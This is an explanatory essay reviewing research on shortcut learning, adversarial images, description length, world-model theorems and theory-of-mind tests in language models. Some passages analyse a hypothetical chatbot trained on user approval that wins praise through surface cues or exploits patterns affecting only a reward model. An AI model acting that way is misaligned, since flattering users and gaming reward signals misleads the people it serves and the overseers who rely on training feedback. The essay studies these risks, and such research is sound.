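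Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report the size of the effect in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Their experiment had the same number of participants, the same kinds of pictures and the same limit on changes, so the data are probably the same. The alteration raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. When people had unlimited time to judge pictures of cats and dogs, they were wrong 13.5% of the time with the real alteration and 8.9% with the control. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the changes may sometimes just hide a useful part of the picture.

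Their main experiments avoid this problem by using much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 steps, and no time limit. Nearly 400 people took part in each. In the most persuasive one, participants saw two copies of the same picture, such as an omelette, with one copy altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They judged which copy looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. Their answers changed with the question, so they weren't just choosing the clearer or more distorted copy. Across the different sizes of change, they agreed with the networks about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With changes of only 2 steps, they agreed 52% of the time. A network that wasn't used to make the alterations matched the other networks 85.3% of the time.

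So people do respond to these patterns, but very weakly, and only when they have nothing better to base their answer on. Someone asked which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat may use a pattern that would never lead them to call a dog a cat.

Some earlier evidence for a stronger resemblance has not held up well. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often predict which label a machine would give to a strange image. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that agreement fell almost to chance with controls for the choice of images and possible answers. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on things like colour. Also, people who can predict a machine's answer are not necessarily fooled by the image themselves.

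### Networks that see more as people do

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got a far larger effect by changing the network that made the alterations. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with adversarially trained versions of it. They showed 119 participants pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked which of nine kinds of animal each picture showed. They measured change as the overall distance between the original and altered pictures, on a scale where two typical photographs are about 130 apart. The main results are for a distance of 30, at which random noise doesn't stop people recognising the animal.

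The ordinary network's alterations hardly affected people. With alterations from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When Gaziv and colleagues used alterations meant to make people see a particular animal, 60% of answers named it, compared with 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size from the ordinary network had no such effect, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the target animal. The disruption was much the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so very short viewing times don't explain the difference.

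These people may not have been fooled, since the adversarially trained network could have added enough of a dog to the picture to make "dog" a reasonable answer. Elsayed and colleagues could reply that people with enough time still saw the original animal, but that reply is less convincing for alterations that still work after 800 milliseconds. Either way, this network, unlike ordinary ones, had identified which small changes affect what people see.

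The definitions from Ilyas and colleagues suggest why images altered to fool adversarially trained networks also affect people. An ordinary network can be fooled through faint patterns that people barely use, so the smallest change that alters its answer has little effect on a person. Adversarial training makes the network rely less on those patterns, so an attacker has to change features that people use as well. Gaziv and colleagues also cite evidence that adversarially trained networks have internal activity closer to that of the primate visual system. The match is imperfect, since people needed changes about twice as large as the networks did for the same disruption. Training against larger changes didn't always help either. Images altered using the network trained against the largest changes disrupted people's answers less efficiently than images altered using the one trained against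 medium changes.

Veerabadran and colleagues found a smaller difference of the same kind. Networks built on self-attention, the mechanism behind most language models, relied slightly more on shape than convolutional networks of similar accuracy. When people directly compared images altered using the two kinds of network, they tended to find the self-attention network's images more like the target. But when the researchers tested each kind separately, the difference was too small to be reliable (52.5% agreement against 51.5%).

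These results support the view that strongly influencing people requires some match with how they process what they see. They are also relevant to training that replaces people with a reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings. A policy could raise its score through patterns that affect only the reward model. Those patterns would probably have little effect on a human reader, so the policy would look persuasive in training without having learned anything that persuades people.

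However, these experiments show a match only in perception. Gaziv and colleagues trained their networks to classify photographs correctly despite small changes to the images, and nothing in that training concerned what a viewer believes or wants. The networks' alterations can make a crab look like a dog to both Anna and Ben, but that wouldn't reveal which of them wants praise for a business plan. The networks also had no access to people's reactions while making the alterations. A system trained on approval learns directly from those reactions, so it might find what works on people by trial and error, without processing anything as they do.

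## When does training prefer a cheap cue to the structure behind it?

Some of the networks described so far learned a shortcut, and others learned the rule that people intended. How well a pattern predicts the labels only partly determines whether training favours it, because a pattern can predict them very well and still be hard for a network to extract.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. For the thumbs-up chatbot, the phrase "I've finally decided to" is highly available because it appears word for word in the message. What the user wants may be more predictive, but the policy has to infer it.

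Hermann and colleagues made artificial data so that they could vary the two properties separately. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, the core feature and the shortcut. The core feature's sign matches the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut's sign matches it at most that often. The researchers mixed both numbers into 100 inputs and multiplied the shortcut by a larger factor than the core feature, so that it took up more of the input. Even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut a little, since it carries some information, so the team measured how much more a network relied on it than that classifier would. This "shortcut bias" ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no excess reliance.

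When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive, and one network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The bias grew with the number of layers and was small in linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs.

Hermann and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for a very wide network with two layers. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the factor that amplifies the feature, and the feature averages +μ for one label and −μ for the other. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. By this rule, the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is more than about 24%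 greater. The derivation makes several simplifying assumptions, so the 24% figure shouldn't be expected to hold in practice, but it shows how easily availability can cancel a small lead in predictivity.

Hermann and colleagues found the same thing with photographs when they trained ResNet-18 to tell water birds from land birds on backgrounds of water or land. As they made the background predict the label more reliably, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird or removing patches of background raised accuracy again, although neither changed how well the background predicted the label.

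### Simplicity bias

Simplicity is one thing that makes a feature available. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures it by the number of cuts needed to separate the labels. A simple feature needs one cut, with positive examples on one side and negative examples on the other. A complex feature needs six, because the labels alternate across seven bands.

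One dataset from Shah and colleagues has a single simple feature that allows 95% accuracy and 49 complex features that each allow 100%. Networks trained on it scored about 95%. Scrambling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones made no difference. The same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was removed from the training data, so they could learn the complex ones. Most shortcuts don't lower accuracy on the standard test, but this one lowered it by about five percentage points.

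One experiment trained four standard image classifiers on pictures that had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The digit was always 0 with cars and 1 with trucks. The classifiers used only the digit, so swapping the photographs did not change their answers. Neither adversarial training nor combining several networks solved the problem.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Researchers often credit it for networks' success on new data, since a simple rule is less likely to fit noise. But *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing the activation function (the small non-linear step inside each unit) can steer a network towards either half of such a double picture. The strength of the bias therefore depends on how well the network's design suits each feature.

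### When the better feature is perfect and just as simple

Training can favour a shortcut over a feature that is equally simple and never wrong, so simplicity can't be the whole explanation. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples, each with 300 inputs. One input always equalled the label. Another, the shortcut, matched the label in 90% of training examples and was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. The classifier got every training example right. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, it scored under 40%, worse than guessing, even though the first input still always equalled the label.

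Puli and colleagues trace this to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. This loss keeps falling as the classifier grows more confident, even after every answer is right. Training therefore keeps widening the margins (how far each example's score is on the correct side of zero) and tends towards the solution that achieves them with the smallest weights. Because the shortcut is so large, a small weight on it gives a wide margin on the 900 or so examples where it is right. The classifier can fit the remaining 100 or so by memorising their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the smallest-weight solution relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature.

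They then changed the objective to discourage very wide margins. On the artificial data, this raised a neural network's accuracy from worse than guessing to 100%. They also tried four such objectives on bird pictures, celebrity photographs and online comments, and measured each classifier's accuracy on the group of examples it handled worst. Ordinary training scored between 60% and 73% on the three datasets, and the best new objective for each scored between 70% and 83%.

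Hermann and colleagues found little shortcut bias in linear networks, which is in some tension with Puli and colleagues' result for a linear classifier. The difference may come from the training objective, because Hermann and colleagues used squared error, which penalises scores that overshoot the label. Their artificial data also had no separate noise inputs to memorise.

The margin explanation may not apply to a policy that learns from reward, because the objective in approval training isn't to reproduce a correct label with ever more confidence. It could still apply to a reward model trained on people's ratings with cross-entropy.

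### Counting the bits

The compression argument says that one compact model of people should beat a long list of rules. To put numbers on this, imagine sending someone a record of how N people reacted to the chatbot, when the recipient already has their messages and the replies. You could state a rule that predicts the reactions and then correct its mistakes. The total cost is

bits to state the rule + N × H(e)

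where e is the share of people the rule gets wrong. H(e) is the entropy of the errors, the average number of bits per person needed to say where they are:

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

Encoding the correct answers takes 0 bits per person with a rule that is never wrong, and 1 bit per person with a rule that is no better than a coin toss. Under the minimum description length principle, we choose the rule with the smallest total of the bits needed to describe the rule and the bits needed to encode the answers using it.

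These numbers are invented. Suppose each person presses a button once. One cue takes 20 bits to state and is wrong for 10% of people. Two cues take 60 bits and are wrong for 4.5%, and a model of minds takes 2,000 bits and is wrong for 4%. In the last row, pretraining has already supplied that model, so the policy needs only 30 bits to invoke it.

| Rule | Bits to state | Bits per person | Total for 100 people | 1,000 people | 10,000 people | 100,000 people |
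|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cue | 20 | 0.469 | 67 | 489 | 4,710 | 46,920 |
| Two cues | 60 | 0.265 | 86 | 325 | 2,708 | 26,537 |
| Model of minds | 2,000 | 0.242 | 2,024 | 2,242 | 4,423 | 26,229 |
| Model from pretraining | 30 | 0.242 | 54 | 272 | 2,453 | 24,259 |

A longer rule gives a shorter total description once the bits it saves across all the people exceed the extra bits needed to state it. The model of minds takes 1,980 more bits to state than one cue and saves 0.227 bits per person, so its total is shorter beyond about 8,700 people. Compared with two cues, it saves only 0.0225 bits per person, and the threshold rises to about 86,000 people.

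Adding the second cue reduces the total number of bits once about 200 people use the chatbot, far fewer than the model requires, and removes most of the errors that the model would have removed. Even with 100,000 people, the model's total is only about 1% lower than the total for two cues. If a longer list of cues reached 4% errors for less than 2,000 bits, the model's total would never be lower, however many people used the chatbot.

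Pretraining can reverse this. If the model takes 30 bits to specify, it beats one cue after about 44 people and beats two cues from the start, since it is both shorter and more accurate than the two cues together. But pretraining might shorten the cues too. If the policy could specify both cues in 10 bits, the model would need about 890 people to overtake them.

### Do networks switch when the count says they should?

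Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested this kind of calculation on real networks. The networks had to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The intended feature was the digit's shape, and its colour was a simpler but usually less reliable cue. The pictures could also carry a watermark from a bank of random patterns. The watermark predicted the label well, but a network could use it only by memorising the patterns.

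They estimated the description length of each rule from how quickly a network learned it, then calculated the dataset size at which a different rule should give the shortest overall description. When they trained networks on datasets of different sizes, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Networks stopped relying on colour at smaller dataset sizes when it was less reliable, and needed more data to start using the watermarks when there were more patterns to memorise. The switch was gradual, perhaps because a network can use two features at once.

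In the watermark experiment, networks relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, which were more predictive but would fail on pictures with new patterns. More data therefore does not always favour the general rule. Similarly, data from millions of similar users might eventually favour an elaborate set of cues that works only on those users.

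The variety of training examples may therefore matter more than their number. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sets of related tasks. When there were many different tasks, memorising them all was complex, which counted heavily against that solution. With fewer tasks, networks could learn a general solution first and switch to a memorised one later in training. By analogy, a chatbot is more likely to learn a general model of minds if its users want very different things for different reasons.

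### Where the count can fail

Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, changes the parameters in small steps that reduce error, but it does not minimise description length. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, show this with a simple artificial language. The network that handles the language correctly is an optimum when the objective is description length, but not under the usual training objectives, even with penalties meant to keep networks simple.

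*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) started with networks that already solved their tasks exactly and continued training them with the usual regularization penalties. The networks drifted away from the exact solutions and performed worse. So even if a model of minds would be the shortest description of people's reactions, training might not find or keep it. Shah and colleagues' networks also kept using a rule that was right 95% of the time when they had enough examples to learn a perfect one.

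The count also assumes that people's reactions follow the same pattern throughout training, as the digits did for Marty and colleagues. But people adapt, so if users notice that the chatbot praises everyone who announces a decision, the praise will please them less and the cue will fail more often. If the cue's error rate rose from 10% to 20% in the invented example, the model of minds would overtake it after about 4,100 people instead of 8,700. A good model of minds might also predict that users would tire of the praise.

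However, each new cue takes only 20 bits, so the extra 1,980 bits that the model needs could instead encode 99 new cues. Adaptation therefore favours the model only if cues stop working faster than the policy can find new ones, or if people change in a pattern that the model captures.

### What pretraining changes

Most of the evidence in this section comes from networks that began with random parameters, where a feature's availability depends on the network's design and the form of the input. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that training tends to strengthen the feature that is easiest to read from the untrained network. A pretrained language model has already learned many features, so a complex feature can be easy to extract by the time approval training starts. Whether a user's beliefs and wishes are among the easily extracted features depends on how much theory of mind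 the model learned in pretraining.

The closest experiment to approval training is *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, by Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023). They used reward to train GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone if the prompt had a target feature and a negative tone otherwise. A second network scored the tone and supplied the reward. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the misleading cue was the word "review" in front of the rating.

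When the target was the easiest to extract from GPT-2, the policy relied on it even though the cue and the target appeared in exactly the same training prompts. In three tasks with harder targets, the policy ignored the misleading cue only once the cue appeared without the target in 1%, 5% (the rating task) and 50% of the training prompts. For the chatbot, the equivalent prompts would come from users who write "I've finally decided to" but don't want praise.

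The policy didn't always learn the target when it stopped using the cue. In most of the tasks, it still had trouble with prompts that had the target but not the cue. In the 50% task, it may have learned to write in a negative tone whatever the prompt. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and each task had only one misleading cue, so we can't infer much about current chatbots from the percentages. But the experiment shows that the bias towards easily extracted features can persist despite both pretraining and a change from labels to reward.

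Training can bring out an ability from pretraining by adding very little information to the model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, on mathematics problems by adjusting only 13 numbers. Its average score on six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, while adjusting every parameter gave 55.2%. The 13 numbers take up 208 bits, more than the 30 in the invented example but far less than 2,000. The model could hardly have learned mathematics from so little information, so most of the ability must have been there already. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that an add-on with less than 0.5% of a model's parameters could reproduce the gains from this kind of training.

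These results support the idea behind the 30-bit row, but they concern mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Morris and colleagues also note that the Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Nobody can infer from these results how many bits it would take to connect a model of minds to a chatbot's choice of reply.

Even when a network has already learned a feature, later training may not use it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained classifiers on top of networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature. When both predicted the new label well, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. This may be why BERT failed to apply its knowledge of grammar on HANS.

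Pretraining also changes which shortcuts a model learns. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) found that learning to fill in hidden words made language models less dependent on single misleading words. Hermann and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet reduced the influence of backgrounds on bird classification but did not remove it. *ModelDiff* (2022) compared bird classifiers with and without that pretraining. Adding a yellow patch made only the classifiers without pretraining more confident that an image showed a land bird, while adding human faces to the background did so only for the pretrained ones.

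### What live feedback changes

A chatbot trained on live user approval affects its own training data, because its replies determine what people rate, whereas an image classifier learns from a fixed set of correctly labelled pictures. If the chatbot always praises users who announce a decision, the data will contain no evidence of which of them would have preferred criticism. If it sometimes criticizes them instead, approval from those who prefer criticism will count against treating the announcement as a cue for praise, though such exceptions may still be too rare to affect what the chatbot learns.

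*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) argues that no amount of passive observation can distinguish a shortcut from a cause, and that a learner needs evidence from interventions. The chatbot does intervene when it varies its replies, which can reveal which replies cause approval, but it doesn't control what its users believe or want. If everyone who writes a certain phrase wants praise, trying different replies will only confirm that praise wins their approval, and training won't reward the policy for distinguishing the phrase from the wish. A chatbot that can ask "Do you want encouragement or objections?" can learn about the wish directly, if training rewards it for asking.

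The premise that one feature is always right also fails for human approval. Shah and colleagues and Puli and colleagues got their most striking results by giving networks such a feature, so any reliance on a shortcut was clearly a mistake. But even a complete account of what Anna believes and wants won't predict every button press, because she may be in a hurry or press the wrong button. Hermann and colleagues' artificial data, where both features are sometimes wrong, is a better comparison. There, a network may rely on a cue because it is easier to extract, but the cue can also deserve some weight because it adds information. A policy that uses the phrase alongside a model of Anna's wishes might be making good use of the evidence.

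## Must a policy that works on everyone contain a model of people?

The compression argument depends on what training happens to find. Some theorists avoid this difficulty by starting with a policy that already performs well in a wide range of situations. They try to prove that someone who saw all its choices could work out how its surroundings behave. If so, the policy must contain that information, however it was trained.

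### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made an early attempt to show that, as their paper's title puts it, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, such as a thermostat that controls a room's temperature.

The good regulator theorem proves much less than its paper's title claims. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that it shows only that one of the best possible regulators gives a fixed response to each state of the system. That response could be the same for every state, so a chatbot that praises every message could count as a model of its users. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a version that covers every good regulator, but this version also allows a trivial model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural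 Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the original theorem relies on premises unlikely to hold in the real world.

### Adapting to every change

Richens and Everitt prove a theorem closer to the slogan, for a policy that makes a single decision in an environment of variables linked by cause and effect. For the chatbot, the decision is a reply, and the variables might include whether a user has just had a setback and whether the user wants encouragement. A utility function gives the value of each decision for each combination of variables. A shift, σ, changes some variables from outside, for example by giving every user a setback, or mixes several such changes at random. The policy receives a description of the shift but no further training.

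Regret is the shortfall from the best possible policy. The theorem requires a regret of at most δ under every shift:

E[ U | π_σ ] ≥ E[ U | π*_σ ] − δ

Here U is the utility, E is the average, π_σ is the policy's behaviour under the shift, and π*_σ is the best possible behaviour under it. If δ is 0, then in almost every such environment the policy's choices reveal which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. This includes all direct and indirect causes of the utility, even those the policy never observes. If δ is small, the choices reveal an approximation, which may miss weak causal links and has errors that grow roughly in proportion to δ.

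The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition. A policy that can control an outcome despite all sorts of disturbances must account for what causes the outcome, then what causes those causes, and so on.

The proof extracts this information by finding the points at which the policy switches from one decision to another. Suppose a reply either encourages or criticises, and earns 1 if that is what the user wants and 0 otherwise. We want to find p, the probability that a user who has just had a setback wants encouragement. We mix a share q of these users with others who all want criticism. Encouragement then earns q × p on average, and criticism earns 1 − q × p. As q rises, the best policy switches from criticism to encouragement when these averages are equal, at q = 1/(2p). If we see the policy switch at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8.

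We can then do the same for users who haven't had a setback. If their probability is different, setbacks affect what users want. The shifts imposed the setbacks from outside, so this shows causation and not just correlation. The full proof repeats the procedure along each causal chain that leads to the utility.

The theorem applies only if some change in the environment would change the best decision. If one reply were best for everyone, a policy could always give that reply without encoding anything about people. Richens and Everitt also assume that the decision doesn't affect the causes of the utility, which is false of a chatbot whose reply changes what the user believes. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to policies that affect their environment.

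### Reaching goals in many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers a policy that observes the current state of one environment and pursues many different goals in it. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and P is the fixed probability that a given action in one state leads to another. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the policy's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is now a failure rate relative to the best policy.

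From the policy alone, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1. The error can be as large as 0.60 if the policy handles only two-step goals, but at most 0.06 for goals of 101 steps and 0.006 for goals of 10,001 steps. Even a policy that often fails must encode accurate probabilities if its goals are long enough.

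The proof resembles an over/under bet. Suppose we want to know how often reassurance makes a hesitant user agree. We have the policy reassure hesitant users ten times, and its first action commits it to a bet that it will get either at most r agreements or more than r. Its goal is to bet correctly. If reassurance works 80% of the time, the best policy bets on "more than r" when r is 7 or less, and on "at most r" when r is 8 or more. The switch at 8 out of 10 shows that the probability is close to 0.8. An imperfect policy may switch slightly early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

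Richens and colleagues tried this on policies they trained in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The policies failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's requirement. The estimates were still accurate on average and improved with longer goals at the rate the theorem predicts.

They also prove that a policy that looks only one step ahead need not encode these probabilities. It has to pick the reply most likely to work, but it doesn't need to represent how likely that is. If every other reply works half the time, the policy will choose reassurance whether it works 51% or 90% of the time. A chatbot trained on a separate rating of each reply doesn't need to encode the probabilities either, unless it also has to adapt to the kind of shifts that Richens and Everitt consider. Training on the outcome of whole conversations would bring it closer to the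 many-step case, where a model is required.

The 2025 theorem assumes a policy with no randomness and a fully visible environment, but chatbots usually choose their replies partly at random and can't see what a user is thinking. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For random policies, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, and the estimates are less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that a policy needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

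### What the theorems imply about people

Suppose a policy got close to the best possible results with every kind of person, whatever its goal and whatever had just happened to that person. To the extent that people fit the assumptions, the policy would have to encode how their responses depend on its actions, and could not rely on a few surface cues alone.

But this information need not include beliefs. The theorems recover relations between variables or states that the theorist has chosen in advance. If the states are the messages so far, the theorems show only that the policy encodes how likely each next message is after each reply. This is a statistical model of responses, and it might not include Anna's belief that her business plan is sound. To recover beliefs, the theorist has to include them among the variables and assume that the policy adapts when they change. Richens and colleagues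 also note that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that it uses the model to plan.

The policy can also be wrong about rare reactions. Suppose one user in a hundred responds to reassurance by losing trust. With 101-step goals and a failure rate of 0.1, the error in that probability can be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability of 0.01, so the theorem allows a policy that ignores the reaction. The theorem also assumes that there is a way back from every state, but a user who loses trust may leave for good.

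A more serious problem is that success on the training population doesn't satisfy the conditions of either theorem. If a few cues are enough to please the thumbs-up chatbot's current users, as in the invented example of counting bits, its regret might become large only when different users arrive.

### Accurate predictors without the expected model

The planet network in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* did well on one task but not on others. Vafa and colleagues trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it on 1% of the gravitational forces on planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

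They also trained the network on forces in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that summarised its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and all five were nonsense. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search found Newton's law in every sample when Vafa and colleagues ran it on a comparison model that had the true masses, velocities and positions.

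Their experiments on the board game Othello suggest that a network might instead learn only enough about the board for its task. They trained networks to predict the next move, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. A chatbot might similarly keep only enough information about a user to choose a reply.

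*From Kepler to Newton* attributes the failure with planets to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network initially treated neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols. It never learned an accurate map of space, which it would have needed to calculate distances and forces. The follow-up used exact coordinates, added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up, and varied how many past positions the network was given.

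The researchers then tested how well a weighted sum of the network's internal activity could reproduce various quantities, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the network received 100 past positions, the score was 0.998 for the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit and about 0.9 for the force. When it received only two, the score was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions provide little data for fitting a curve, but they are enough to work out how the planet is moving, and the force determines how that motion changes.

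So the network without Newton's model had Kepler's earlier one instead, and it made better predictions than the network that encoded the force. By analogy, a chatbot with a long record of a user's reactions might do best by continuing the pattern, without working out what the user believes. But the follow-up used a simpler simulation, and finding the force in a network's activity doesn't show that the network would use it on a new task.

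Language models also seem to do arithmetic without the expected method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes them as using a "bag of heuristics", many crude rules that work in combination. To add 47 and 36, for example, one rule might favour answers in the eighties and another might favour answers that end in 3. Neither rule alone would pick out 83, but together they would. The researchers linked one unit, which favours answers such as 5, 05 and 005, to two rules, one about the digits of the result and the other about results between 4 and 6.

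### Why the theorems survive

These findings don't contradict the theorems. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an accurate estimate of what will happen next after each action. The planet network had no actions to choose, but it predicted what would happen next almost perfectly. The 2025 theorem doesn't require the information to take the form of a compact explanation like Newton's law, which also works for other tasks. A bag of heuristics that got every sum right would contain all the information in an addition table, even if no part of it carried digits. The theorems therefore don't show whether a policy contains a compact model of people or an enormous collection of cues that works equally well everywhere.

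The theorems also imply that a policy without the relevant information must do badly in some of the situations they cover. Shortcut research has repeatedly found failures of this kind, such as the X-ray classifier that did worse at a new hospital and BERT's errors when two nouns swapped places. These failures are evidence that the systems weren't general. They are consistent with the theorems but weaken the case for applying them to a system just because it did well in training.

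A current chatbot handles a much wider range of people and requests than any of the networks in these experiments, so it may come closer to the generality that the theorems require. Researchers can't easily tell how close, because measuring its regret would require knowing the best possible reply to each person. They have to rely on narrower tests, such as whether a model can track what someone believes when the story changes.

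## Is theory of mind in language models itself a shortcut?

In a false-belief task, psychologists test whether children can track beliefs by telling them a story in which a character believes something untrue. The story of Sally's sandwich is one example. In another, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, and she reads the label. The child knows that the bag contains popcorn but should say that Sam expects chocolate, which requires keeping Sam's belief separate from the facts.

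A language model might answer correctly in the same way, or it might have learned from similar stories that the character always believes the label or always looks where the object used to be. Those rules give the right answer on every standard version of the task without requiring any concept of belief.

### The dispute of 2023

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave such tasks to several language models and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. The best model, GPT-3.5, solved 93% of the tasks, about the level of a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). For a later version of the study, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds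 do.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to Kosinski's own stories. In the original story about the bag, GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99% to "chocolate" as Sam's belief. It should have dropped that answer after any of these changes, but the probability stayed high:

- The bag is made of transparent plastic (95%).
- Sam can't read (98%).
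- A friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and Sam believes the friend (97%).
- Sam filled the bag with popcorn and wrote the label herself (87%).

GPT-3.5 wasn't consistent about the transparent bag. When the prompt was "She loves eating" instead of "She believes that the bag is full of", it favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%. Adding a space to the story apparently reversed that result.

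Another of Ullman's changes tests more directly for a shortcut. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too, and then both come back. In the original story, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that John would think the cat was in the basket. Ullman's version asked about Mark, who had moved the cat himself, and GPT-3.5 still assigned 99% probability to the basket. A model that had learned to name the place where the object isn't would be expected to do the same.

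Kosinski had argued that either the tests are valid and language models have theory of mind, or the tests are flawed and psychologists may have to stop using them on children. Ullman rejects both options. He argues that a test can be good evidence about a child but poor evidence about a machine, because we expect them to get their answers differently. He also thinks a few telling failures should outweigh a high average score. For example, a machine that gets the times tables right but fails at 213 × 261 hasn't learned to multiply.

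In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024; first version 2023), Shapira, Levy and colleagues compared the models to von Osten's horse. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) cites their stress tests and Ullman's as evidence that models' sensitivity to beliefs breaks down under minor changes.

But a model can fail an altered story for other reasons. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed the story about the transparent container a little at a time to find out which step models were missing. Models often failed to make the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This identifies the failure more precisely, but the failure still counts somewhat against the models' theory of mind, because knowing that people learn by looking is part of understanding minds.

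### How newer models do

The standard task is now easy for the best models. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% that the character would look in the container where they would expect the object, and 0% that they would look where it really was. Human adults were less accurate because knowing the true location made them overestimate the chance that the character would look there, a bias called the curse of knowledge. This difference suggests that GPT-5 wasn't reaching its answers in quite the same way as people.

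Some models still make mistakes on altered stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote 14 new stories with changes like Ullman's, because newer models may have seen his stories in training. Each story was worth one point, with half a point for a nearly correct explanation. On ten of the stories, Claude scored 10 out of 10 when it reasoned before answering and 7 when it didn't. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini, which also reason first, scored between 8.5 and 9.

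GPT-5 got one of the other four stories right, and the other models got none. In these stories, someone moves an object while its owner is away, but the owner can see it on returning because it is in a transparent container or on top of something. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude's reasoning summary described this as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

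De Haan and colleagues think models fail here because they can't picture the scene. They doubt that the models are just matching a familiar pattern, since that wouldn't explain their success on the other stories. But most of the same models did well on stories about a transparent container with a misleading label, so the models can sometimes infer that people know what they can see. The familiar plot of leaving and returning may have made them overlook this here. Four stories are too few to settle the question, and a person might also expect Adu to glance at the chest first.

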